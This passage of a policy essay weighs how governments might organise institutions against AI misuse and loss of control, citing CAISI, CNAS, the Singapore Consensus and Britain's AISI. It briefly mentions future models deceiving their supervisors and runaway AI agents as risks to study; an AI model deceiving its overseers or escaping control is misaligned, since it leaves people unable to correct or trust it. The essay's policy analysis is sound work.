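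There are good reasons to keep some of the work apart, however. Cyber-attacks are frequent, and ministers want an immediate response to each. In a single agency, the people studying whether next year's models will deceive their supervisors would be obvious candidates for reassignment when a hospital network failed. Separate staff, money and leadership would protect that slower work. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, one of them within days of being hired, and if one institution handles everything, a bad appointment weakens the defence against both risks.

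The remedies differ as well. A body that develops vaccines needs biologists and close ties to hospitals and drug companies, none of which help with a deceptive AI agent. Uuk and colleagues similarly advise analysing loss of control separately from misuse.

Governments could divide the work by task instead of by type of catastrophe. CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government build up its awareness of AI risks, its ability to adapt policy quickly, and its readiness for incidents. The work of building awareness is easy to share, since one institute can test a model for both mass-casualty and existential risks and one office can receive all the reports. Responses are easier to separate, because a health agency should run a vaccination campaign and a cyber agency should disconnect an infected network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) is organized similarly,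 with assessment in one chapter, control in another, and incident response under societal resilience.

Britain already divides the work roughly this way. AISI tests models for both dangers, while the AI Biosecurity Lab and the National Cyber Security Centre concentrate on defence. No one in this arrangement can order a company to stop. If Parliament created that power, it would probably do better to give it to a separate regulator that acted on AISI's findings, so that companies would still have some reason to be open with AISI's testers.

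None of these designs deals well with misuse by the government. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that whoever controlled an aligned AGI could use it to dominate everyone else, and a president or prime minister would be well placed to do this. An institute inside the Cabinet Office, or one whose staff report to the White House, could warn the country's leader about terrorists and runaway AI agents, but would find it much harder to investigate the leader. That job would have to go to a court, a legislature or an auditor whom the leader couldn't dismiss.
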